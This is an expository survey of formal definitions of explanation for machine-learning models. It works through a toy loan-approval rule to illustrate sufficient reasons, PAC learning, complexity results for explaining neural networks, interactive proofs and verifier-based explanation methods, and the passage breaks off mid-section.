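# Formal models of explanation in learning theory and theoretical computer science

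## What does a formal definition of explanation have to specify?

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it maps inputs to outputs, such as a loan application to a yes or a no. Often nobody can tell why a given input leads to a given output, not even the engineers who trained the model. The field of explainable AI builds tools to find out why. Formal models of explanation are the part of this field that belongs to learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples it takes to learn something, and to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. They define "explanation" precisely enough to prove theorems about it, for instance that no fast algorithm can find explanations of a certain kind.

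Most explainability research works without a formal definition of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's answers, about 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only about 11% contained any formal definition of what explanations should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They see no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. They argue that deep learning could develop working methods before theory because prediction scores gave it a clear signal of progress, which explanation research lacks.

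Suppose a bank's model f uses three yes/no features of a loan applicant: income, savings and a guarantor. It approves the loan if at least two of them hold. One applicant has income and savings but no guarantor, so the model approves. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, this applicant is the input (1,1,0), and f(1,1,0) = 1. There are only eight possible inputs, so we can check any claim about explanations of this rule by hand, even though the rule is easy to understand without one.

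### The parts of a definition

"Explain the model" can mean explaining one decision or the whole function. The applicant cares about one decision, and income and savings determine it, since a guarantor could not change the outcome. Such a set of features is called a sufficient reason, meaning that its values fix the model's decision whatever values the other features take. A regulator may care about the whole function, and income and savings are not enough to explain that, because for somebody with income and no savings the decision depends on whether they have a guarantor. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) treats explaining one decision and explaining the whole function as separate computational problems. A global sufficient reason has to suffice for every input, and for the bank's rule only the full set of three features does.

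Somebody else may want to know how the model arrives at its outputs. One network could add up the three features and approve an applicant if the sum exceeds 1.5. Another could check each of the three pairs of features and approve an applicant who has both features in any pair. Both networks give the same outputs for all eight applicants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. An explanation that adds the features and compares the sum with 1.5 is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

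A definition also has to specify who the explanation is for. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, is in a language the audience can understand, and fulfils its purpose. Merry, Riddle and Warren warn that an explanation can be complete and valid even if the model it explains is wrong about the world. For example, an explanation could correctly describe why the bank's model approves people even if the model is wrong about who will repay. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) specifies much the same elements (target group, thing explained, context and goal), and also requires the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to somebody's understanding.

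These definitions name the parts of an explanation but leave a person to judge what each part should contain. The mathematical theories specify the parts more crudely, treating the audience as a learner with a fixed stock of prior knowledge or a computer with a fixed time limit. Something real is lost in this simplification, as some of the theorists acknowledge. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) claim only that their notion of interpretability can be compared with what practitioners already believe, not that it is the right one.

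What the recipient can do with the model matters as much as what they know. An engineer at the bank can read every weight, while the applicant usually sees one decision. An auditor may have query access, which means they can get the model's output on inputs they choose without seeing its internals. An auditor allowed eight queries needs no explanation of the bank's rule.

The last thing to specify is the test of success, on which people differ most. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) starts from what the recipient will do with the explanation, and sorts explanations by the question they answer: why this outcome, why not another, or how to get a better one. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) uses prediction as the test. Its example is a model that seems to tell cows from camels but responds to the background, meadow or desert. "It is a meadow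 detector" is a good explanation because anyone can test it on a picture of a cow in a desert. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates correctness, a property of the explanation, from understanding, a state of the user. Most of the theorems concern correctness, with some formal stand-in for the user.

### True explanations that fail

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example E(f,x) = f(x), which explains a model's output by repeating it, and calls it "perfectly faithful". For a loan decision, this explanation depends on the model, is specific to the applicant and is not made up, but it tells an approved applicant only that the model approved the loan. Suppose the model uses three yes/no features, the first two being income and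 savings. Of the 2⁸ = 256 yes/no functions of these features, 128 approve the applicant (1,1,0), and repeating the decision rules out none of these. Telling the applicant that income and savings suffice for approval rules out the functions that refuse (1,1,1), leaving 64.

At the other extreme, the bank could hand over every weight of the network and every intermediate value in the calculation. This full trace proves that the model produces the output, since anyone could in principle redo the arithmetic. For a large network, though, there is too much arithmetic for a person to redo by hand. Čyras and colleagues describe an earlier version of this problem in the first expert systems, which were programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. They explained a decision by listing the rules that had led to it, but the lists left out the system's general goals and strategy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi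 make the same point about neural networks, where researchers know every operation to arbitrary precision and still do not understand the whole.

European law now treats credit decisions similarly. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, which Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* discusses, neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description is sufficient on its own.

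A definition has to require that an explanation add to what the recipient knows and that the recipient be able to use it. Learning theory has tools for measuring how much an explanation adds, and complexity theory has tools for measuring the recipient's ability to use it.

### Learning theory

A formal definition represents prior knowledge as a hypothesis class H, the set of functions the model is assumed to come from. If the applicant knows only that the model is some function of three yes/no features, H has 256 members. If the applicant knows that the bank approves anyone with at least k of the features, for some k from 0 (everybody) to 4 (nobody), H has five members.

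Leslie Valiant proposed the standard account of learning from such a class in 1984. A learner sees m examples, each an input with the model's output, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The class H is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any error ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, the learner can use a finite number of examples to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function that disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples m can depend on ε and δ, but the same m must work for every true function in H and every distribution. Many authors also require the learner to run fast.

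For a finite class the number of examples is easy to derive. Let the learner pick any function in H that agrees with all m examples. A function with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad functions, so the probability that even one of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). To push this down to δ it is enough to take

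m ≥ (1/ε)·(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives 86 examples for the 256 functions and 47 for the five threshold rules. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the class size, but it can still become too large to be useful. For the class of all yes/no functions of 30 features, ln |H| is about 740 million, and the bound gives over seven billion examples when there are only about one billion possible inputs. Someone who assumes nothing about the model can hardly generalise from examples of its behaviour.

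Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of all 256 functions has VC dimension 8, since it can label all eight applicants arbitrarily. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1: they can label an applicant with one feature either way, but of two applicants they can never approve the one with fewer features and refuse the one with more. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and a class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable at all. (A related measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the functions in a class can fit random labels.)

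Query access lets the learner choose the inputs. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a threshold rule. The approval of (1,1,0) means that k is 0, 1 or 2. One query on (1,0,0), which the model rejects, then shows that k = 2, so the applicant knows the entire function. Without knowing that the bank uses a threshold rule, the applicant would have learned only the decision for (1,0,0) from that query.

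### Complexity classes

With three features, we can answer any question about the model by checking eight cases, but with 100 features there are about 10³⁰ cases. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, which here includes the description of the model. Five classes matter for explanation, and one question about a classifier is enough to introduce each.

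| Class | Question about a classifier | Answer for the applicant with income and savings |
|---|---|---|
| P | Does the model approve this input? | Yes |
| NP | Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | Yes for k = 1: take away the savings |
| coNP | Do these features fix the decision, whatever the others are? | Yes for income and savings together |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ) | Is there any set of at most k features that fixes the decision? | No for k = 1, yes for k = 2 |
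| #P | With these features fixed, how many of the remaining possible inputs does the model approve? | With income fixed at yes, three of four |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Running the model on one input is such a problem. For a problem in NP, finding an answer may be hard, but every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a changed application can certify that a small change flips the decision, and running the model on it checks this. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls a set of features contrastive if changing their values can alter the outcome, so the NP question is whether a small contrastive set exists.

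In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short certificate. For example, the claim that income and savings suffice for approval can be refuted by one applicant who has both and is refused, but there is no apparent proof of comparable length that the claim is true. A typical problem at the second level of the hierarchy is to decide whether there is a set of features that fixes the decision for all values of the rest. This combines the difficulty of finding the set with the difficulty of checking it, which is a coNP problem even when the set is given. #P contains counting problems, and dividing the count in the last row by the number of possibilities gives a probability. If all values of savings and guarantor are equally likely, an applicant with income has a 3/4 chance of approval. This is the precision of "has income" as a reason, which is the probability that an input sharing the stated features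 gets the same decision.

For multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, Barceló and colleagues proved that each of the last four questions is complete for its class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. Complexity theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that NP is harder than P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is harder than NP, and #P is harder still. If they are right, no algorithm answers these questions quickly for every network. The result concerns the worst case, so the questions may be much easier to answer for a particular network.

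### Interactive proofs

In practice the bank supplies the explanation, and the applicant may have good reason to doubt it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a model of this situation in 1985. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an honest verifier, who must run in polynomial time and may toss coins. Completeness is the probability that an honest prover convinces the verifier of something true. Soundness is the probability that no dishonest prover convinces the verifier of something false. Textbooks often require 2/3 for both, since repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict pushes both close to 1. An NP certificate is the simplest case, with one message and no error.

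A spot check illustrates completeness and soundness. Suppose the bank's model has 30 binary features and the bank claims that income and savings alone guarantee approval. The applicant cannot try all 268 million combinations of the other 28 features, but with query access can try 300 at random. If the claim is true, every test results in approval, so completeness is 1. If the model rejects 1% of the combinations, all 300 tests miss them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so soundness against a claim that is wrong by that much is about 95%. If the model rejects only one combination, the check will almost certainly miss the error. Interaction with a powerful prover can do far better. Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that every true coNP statement has an interactive proof. A verifier who has the model's description could therefore in principle check the exact claim that the two features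 suffice without trying all the combinations, though the prover may need an enormous amount of computation.

A proof can convince a verifier that a statement is true without explaining why. In a zero-knowledge proof, for example, the verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true. The interaction between prover and verifier has nonetheless become a model for supervising AI systems. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger, untrusted prover.

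### Five meanings of "explain"

Researchers have formalised several of these meanings of "explain". An explanation can be a set of features that settles a decision, such as income and savings. It can be information for a learner, such as the refusal of (1,0,0) for someone who knows that the bank uses a threshold. It can be a simpler model learned from the original to replace it, such as a short decision tree that imitates a large network. It can be a message that a sceptic can check, as in Merlin-Arthur classifiers, where an untrusted prover chooses the features. Or it can be an account of the model's internals, such as which units add and which compare. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. "Income and savings suffice" gives the applicant a complete reason for the approval but doesn't show an engineer whether the network adds up features or checks pairs.

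## When do a few input features explain a decision, and how hard are they to find?

Under the bank's two-out-of-three rule, {income, savings} is a sufficient reason for approving our applicant, who has no guarantor. To define this for any model f and input x, let S be a set of features, and write (x_S; z) for the input that agrees with x on S and with some other input z everywhere else. Then S is a sufficient reason for f(x) if

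f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every input z.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so we want small ones. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

For our applicant, {income, savings} is both minimal and minimum. But suppose another bank approves anyone who either owns a house or has income, savings and a guarantor. For an applicant with all four, {house} is the minimum sufficient reason. {income, savings, guarantor} is also minimal, though it is three times as long. The gap can be as wide as the number of features allows. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a model with d features can have a sufficient reason of size 1 and also a minimal one of size d − 1.

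A minimal sufficient reason is easy to find if we can check whether a given set of features suffices. We start with all the features, go through them one at a time, and drop each one if the remaining features still suffice. This takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order. At the second bank, trying to drop the house first leaves us with the other three features. No such shortcut is known for minimum reasons, and the obvious method is to search through all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features.

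The applicant may also want a contrastive reason, a set of features for which changing only their values can flip the decision. {income} is one, since losing the income would lead to a refusal. {savings} is another, but {guarantor} is not.

A set S of features is a sufficient reason exactly when no change outside S flips the decision, which means that the features outside S are not a contrastive reason. A sufficient reason must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Since {income} and {savings} are both contrastive, any sufficient reason for our applicant must include both. For an applicant with all three features, no single change leads to a refusal, but changing any two features does. Each of the three pairs is therefore a minimum sufficient reason, and the bank could give any of them as the explanation.

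### Comparing kinds of model

Practitioners often say that decision trees and linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Barceló and colleagues made this claim precise enough to prove. For a given question about a model's decisions, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question belongs to a strictly easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

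They compare three classes. A decision diagram (strictly, a free binary decision diagram) is a flowchart that asks about one feature at a time, never asks about the same feature twice on a path, and ends in yes or no. Decision trees are the special case in which paths never merge. A perceptron adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the sum reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network that computes weighted sums in several layers, and its hidden units replace negative sums with zero. (This replacement is the function relu(s) = max(0, s).)

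| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

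These explanations are easy to find for perceptrons because we can rank the features by importance. Written as a perceptron, the bank's rule gives each feature weight 1 and approves if the sum is at least 1.5. A feature's importance is the amount by which flipping it would lower the sum. For our applicant, income and savings have importance 1, and the guarantor has importance −1, since gaining one would raise the sum. We find the smallest change that reverses the decision by flipping features in order of importance. The first flip lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the bank rejects the applicant. We find a minimum sufficient reason by fixing the most important features and giving the others their worst values. With only income fixed, the sum can fall to 1, but with income and savings fixed it never falls below 2, so those two features are a minimum sufficient reason.

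For a decision diagram, an algorithm can work backwards from the yes and no endings, computing at each node the fewest flips that lead to the opposite answer. Counting works similarly. The NP-complete entry may be surprising because it holds even for decision trees, where anyone can read off the path an input takes. The features on that path are always a sufficient reason, but they may not be the shortest one. If a tree for the bank's rule tests for the guarantor first, our applicant's path has three features, one more than necessary.

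Perceptrons are easier than decision diagrams for finding minimum sufficient reasons but harder for counting, so their ranking depends on the task. Exact counting is #P-complete for perceptrons, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for multilayer perceptrons.

Neural networks are hard to explain in this sense because we can quickly turn any logical formula into a network that computes it. Barceló and colleagues do this by building logic gates out of ReLU units. For inputs that are 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) computes NOT, and relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND, since it equals 1 only if all n inputs are 1. We can build OR from these two.

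Deciding whether a formula is true for every assignment of its variables is a classic coNP-complete problem. To solve it by checking a sufficient reason, we first evaluate the formula on any assignment x. If the formula is false, the answer is no. If it is true, we build the network that computes the formula and check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for the network's output on x. The empty set fixes no features, so it is sufficient exactly when the network outputs 1 on every input, which means that the formula is always true. A fast way to check sufficient reasons for every network would therefore solve every coNP problem quickly, and P would equal NP. The same translation shows that counting the inputs on which a network outputs 1 is as hard as counting the assignments that make a formula true. The networks in these arguments are built from formulas, not trained on data.

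The table does not separate shallow networks from deep ones, since the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. To separate them, Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem as a small number and asks how the running time depends on it. Here the small number is k, the number of features we may change. Trying every set of k features takes about nᵏ steps. For some problems there are much better algorithms, with a running time such as 2ᵏ·n, where k no longer appears in the exponent of n. For others, complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, and they sort these problems into levels of difficulty. The levels in this result correspond to the depth of circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. (The bank's rule is a majority gate with three inputs.)

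For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the smallest-change question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The question is therefore at level 10 or below for networks with 6 layers, and at level 11 or above for networks with 36. If the levels differ in difficulty, 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks with respect to this question. The theorem only separates networks whose numbers of layers are far apart, so it doesn't show whether 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 12-layer ones. It also applies only to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

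It is doubtful that any of this measures how well people understand a model. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they add that the ranking of models depends on which questions one picks. NeurIPS published the reviews of their paper, and one reviewer objects that the paper links interpretability to complexity by definition, without examining whether the link is adequate. Another reviewer offers a counterexample. Suppose a bank publishes a list of conditions, each a set of features, and approves anyone who meets at least one condition in full. For somebody who meets a condition, the minimum sufficient reason is the shortest condition they meet. For somebody who was refused, it is the smallest set of missing features that rules out every condition, and finding that set is NP-hard, even though the list is equally readable in both cases.

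Conversely, a perceptron with 10,000 features counts as easy, although nobody could take in its weights and its minimum sufficient reasons may contain thousands of features. I would read the table as showing how much computation it takes to answer particular questions about a model, which matters to anyone who has to supply the answers. I would not use it to judge how readable a model is.

### Settling for high precision

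A sufficient reason must hold without exception, so it can be very long. Blanc and colleagues note that in some models one feature settles the decision 99% of the time, but only the full set of features always settles it. A natural relaxation is to ask only for a set of features with high precision. The precision of income alone was 3/4.

This relaxation makes the worst case harder. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) studies the problem of deciding whether some set of at most k features reaches a given precision, when the model is a Boolean circuit and its inputs are uniformly random. For any precision threshold of at least 1/2 and below 1, this problem is complete for NPᴾᴾ, a class that theorists assume is much harder than NP. The NP part comes from searching through the sets of features, and the PP part comes from checking one set, which requires deciding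 whether a proportion of an enormous number of inputs reaches the threshold.

Random sampling lets us check a set of features quickly if we accept a small error in the precision, but finding a small set is still hard. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a companion paper, shows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of the smallest set to within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. Listing all d features gives a set at most d times too large, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

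For decision trees, we can compute a feature set's precision exactly by summing over the leaves, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the decision problem drops to NP. For models in general, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) repeats the assessment that exact computation is unlikely to be practical.

Dropping features one at a time also doesn't work when we only require high precision. The procedure relies on a sufficient reason staying sufficient when we add features, but adding a feature can lower precision. For our applicant, {income} has precision 3/4, but {income, guarantor} has precision only 1/2, because somebody with income and no guarantor gets approved only if they have savings.

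The procedure can keep more features than necessary. Imagine a bank that refuses only applicants with exactly two of the three features, so it approves an applicant who has all three. Suppose we want precision of at least 0.6. Fixing any two of this applicant's features gives precision 1/2, so we can't drop any single feature and the procedure stops with all three. But the empty set would have been enough, because the bank approves five of the eight possible inputs, which gives precision 5/8. This is an obstacle to fast algorithms. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding even a minimal set with a given precision is NP-hard for decision trees.

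### A fast algorithm for most inputs

Blanc and colleagues avoid these hardness results by weakening the guarantee. Their algorithm may fail on a small fraction of inputs, and it needs only query access to the model. It uses noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the model's output changes when we replace each feature of a random input, with some small probability p, by a random value. The algorithm builds a set of features for an input x as follows.

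1. Start with the empty set and the model f.
2. Estimate, for each feature, how much the noise sensitivity falls on average if we fix that feature.
3. Add the feature with the largest fall to the set, and fix it to its value in x. Then repeat step 2 with the restricted model, until the set has k features.
4. Estimate the precision of the set by sampling. Return the set if the precision is high enough, and otherwise report failure.

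Anchors, a popular method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, also adds one feature at a time but picks the one that most increases precision. Blanc and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two particular features is 1, and the other d − 2 features are irrelevant. Fixing any single feature, relevant or not, leaves the precision at 1/2, so Anchors may add every irrelevant feature. Noise sensitivity distinguishes the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. With p = 0.1, each feature flips with probability 0.05, and the output changes if exactly one of the two relevant features flips, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing one relevant feature lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged.

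The theorem bounds the size of the returned set in terms of C(f), the average size of the smallest sufficient reason over uniformly random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over a random input, the algorithm returns a set that has precision at least 1 − ε and size at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ. The size bound does not depend on the total number of features d, but the running time is polynomial in d.

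The proof treats the algorithm's choices for each input as a path through one huge decision tree, and the algorithm computes only that path. A theorem by Clifford Smyth implies that if most inputs have short sufficient reasons, some shallow decision tree approximates the model well. Earlier work on learning decision trees shows that choosing features by noise sensitivity produces a tree not much deeper than that one.

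The bound on the size of an explanation is a polynomial of high degree. Tracing the steps of the proof shows that it contains C(f)⁶ and at least the 27th power of 1/(εδ), a factor of at least 10⁵⁴ if ε and δ are both 0.1. The theorem shows that explanations need not grow with the number of features, but not that they are short enough to read. The algorithm also doesn't look for the smallest set for a particular input. In the bank's rule all three features have equal scores, so the algorithm may start with the guarantor and return all three features for our applicant.

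The guarantee also assumes yes/no features and uniformly random inputs. Blanc and colleagues think this is a limit of the current proof, not of the approach, since Smyth's theorem holds whenever the features are independent. But uniform inputs are a poor model for many kinds of data, such as images, because a uniformly random image is noise.

### Which inputs should count?

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision under every possible completion, including ones that never occur. Suppose everyone with an income also has savings. Then {income} is enough to explain our applicant's approval among people who exist, but the strict definition also requires savings, only because a hypothetical applicant with an income and no savings would be rejected.

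*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model that labels inputs as realistic or not, and ignores completions labeled unrealistic. In its example, a decision tree tells images of 0 from images of 1, and a set of pixels might fail to be sufficient only because filling in the rest of the image with part of a cat changes the tree's output.

Adding the detector makes explanations at least as hard to compute as explanations of the detector itself, under mild conditions on the two models. The proof makes the classifier trivial, so that the only thing left to explain is which inputs the detector accepts. If the detector is a neural network, decision diagrams and perceptrons become as hard to explain as neural networks. For both, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete, finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and counting becomes #P-complete. Even when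 the classifier and detector are both perceptrons, finding the smallest change goes from P to NP-complete. One would expect to need a neural detector, since recognising realistic inputs is often harder than classifying them.

We can also ask about all applicants instead of one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* calls a class of models more locally interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if explaining one decision is strictly easier than explaining the whole function, and more globally interpretable if the reverse is true. Under the strict definition, there is exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, the set of all features that can ever change a decision. Every global sufficient reason must contain these features, and together they are sufficient. This set often includes nearly every feature.

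The relaxed version is more useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* treats all these problems as the single problem of finding a small set S whose value v(S) reaches a threshold. For a local sufficient reason, v(S) is the precision of S for one input, while for a global one it is the average precision over all inputs. The bank's rule illustrates the difference.

| Features fixed | Precision for our applicant | Average precision over all applicants |
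|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Income and guarantor | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The local value goes up, down and up again, while the global value never falls. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global value never falls for any model or distribution. An extra fact can be misleading about one person, but on average it can't make the decision harder to predict, so dropping features one at a time works again for global explanations. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, this method finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The local problem stays NP-hard for neural networks even with such a dataset.

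Bassan and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, a feature's contribution to the global value never shrinks as the set around it grows, which is called supermodularity. In the last column, for example, the first two features add 1/8 each and the third adds 1/4. Under the same condition, contributions to contrastive reasons never grow, which is called submodularity. Because of these properties, a greedy algorithm that adds the most valuable feature at each step finds a global reason whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For contrastive reasons, the factor grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dataset. For local reasons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains a single point.

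So it can be easier to explain a model's decisions on average than to explain one of them. But income and guarantor, which together have an average precision of 3/4, predict the decision for our applicant no better than a coin flip. The relaxed global reason is also no longer unique, and some models with n features have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal relaxed global reasons.

Computing Shapley values, probably the best-known way to score features, involves similar counting problems. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. For our applicant, income and savings get 1/3 each and the guarantor gets −1/6, even though the guarantor plays no part in the sufficient reason. The scores always add up to the actual output minus the average output, here 1 − 1/2. A fast algorithm for computing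 them could therefore be used to count the inputs the model approves, which is #P-hard for perceptrons and neural networks. For decision trees, Amir and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms. They also cite work by Van den Broeck and colleagues showing that the difficulty differs between independent features and naive Bayes distributions, where features are independent only once some other variable is known.

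### Computing reasons for neural networks

To prove that a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's decision, researchers use verifiers, programs that prove that no input in a given region leads to a certain output. They usually weaken the definition of sufficiency first. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) lets the other features vary only within a small radius of their actual values, instead of taking any value. It then describes the familiar procedure of dropping features one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the remaining ones are still sufficient. This takes one check per feature, and each check is an NP-hard problem.

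The meaning of an explanation depends on the radius within which the image is allowed to change. If no change within that radius flips the decision, the empty set is already a sufficient reason, so a short explanation may show only that the network is stable around this input.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up the computation of verified explanations by up to a factor of ten on small networks. For networks with tens of millions of parameters, one explanation still takes on the order of an hour per image, even though those networks were trained to be easy to verify. It also relies on a weaker definition of explanation that allows for features the verifier leaves undecided. The networks in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) are much smaller. Its test of how running time grows with image size used a network with two hidden layers of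 50 units, kept small so that fewer runs would time out. Adding layers slowed the paper's method more than it slowed VeriX, an existing explainer based on a verifier.

Another approach is to use networks that are easier to explain. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, like a perceptron with each weight replaced by a curve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of ranking features by importance to these models. For each feature, a verifier bounds how far that feature's network could push the total towards the opposite decision, tightening the bounds only until the features can be ranked. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the fewest top-ranked features that are sufficient. This gives a minimum sufficient reason, not just a minimal one, and the number of checks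 on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

On breast cancer data, these explanations contained 4 features on average and took 36 seconds, while dropping features one at a time left about 16 features and took over 10 minutes. The advantage was smaller on a credit dataset, where dropping the least sensitive features first gave explanations of nearly the same size (3.82 features against 3.76) but took three times as long. On FICO HELOC, a home equity loan dataset, the new method found shorter explanations (5.6 features against 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds against 250).

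In the same experiments, Bassan and colleagues replaced each of the verifier's checks with 1,000 evenly spaced test points. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on FICO HELOC were sufficient.

Additive models can't represent interactions, such as savings mattering only for people without an income. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models that become substantially more accurate by adding networks for groups of features. For these models, finding a minimum sufficient reason is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even with a fixed limit on group size. The paper still computes such reasons with verifiers and optimisation solvers, but notes that existing verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

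One can also train a network to explain its own predictions. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) adds a second output that marks some of the input features as the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the unmarked features altered. It is penalised for changing its prediction and for marking too many features. For images, an attack algorithm searches for the small changes to the unmarked pixels that most disrupt the prediction. The table gives the results.

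| Data and network | Pixels marked | Reasons that survived the attack | Time per image | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), feed-forward network | 1.4% | 99.3% | about 10⁻⁶ s | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | about 10⁻⁵ s | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (photos), ResNet-50 | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 10⁻⁴ s | −4.7 |

Anchors needed about two minutes per image on ImageNet, so this method is far faster. But surviving an attack does not prove that a reason is sufficient, because a stronger attack might succeed. About one in five of the ImageNet reasons failed even this test. The method also explains only networks trained in this way, and the training lowers accuracy somewhat. With BERT, a language model, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the reasons were long. For film reviews, they contained 29% of the text when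 the test replaced the other words with a blank token, and 50% when it replaced them with random words.

Whether a set of features counts as a sufficient reason can depend on how the other features are changed. Bassan and colleagues tested the same Anchors explanations on MNIST in three ways. Of these explanations, 97.5% held up against an attack on the other pixels and 91% held up when those pixels took random values, but only 16% did when they were set to black.

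## When does an explanation tell its recipient something new about the model?

An applicant may learn nothing from a sufficient reason, even if it is correct and short. Suppose the applicant already knows that the bank never refuses somebody for having an extra feature. Then the approval of (1,1,0) implies the approval of (1,1,1), so the applicant could have worked out on their own that income and savings suffice.

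Günther and colleagues define informativeness relative to prior knowledge, which they represent as a hypothesis class F that contains the model f. The prediction f(x₀) narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give x₀ the same output. F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be valid. The explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. It is informative if F_explain also has strictly lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict, meaning that it is worse at fitting random labels.

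The stronger condition matters because an explanation can rule out functions without narrowing down the model's behaviour. For example, the output of a decision tree with at most three levels and continuous features is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at x₀. For each of these, shifting the split slightly gives a tree that is not ruled out and makes the same decisions on any given sample.

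### Rademacher complexity

Write +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ, toss a fair coin for each one to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class that best matches the coin tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the average score of the best match:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n)·(σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)) ].

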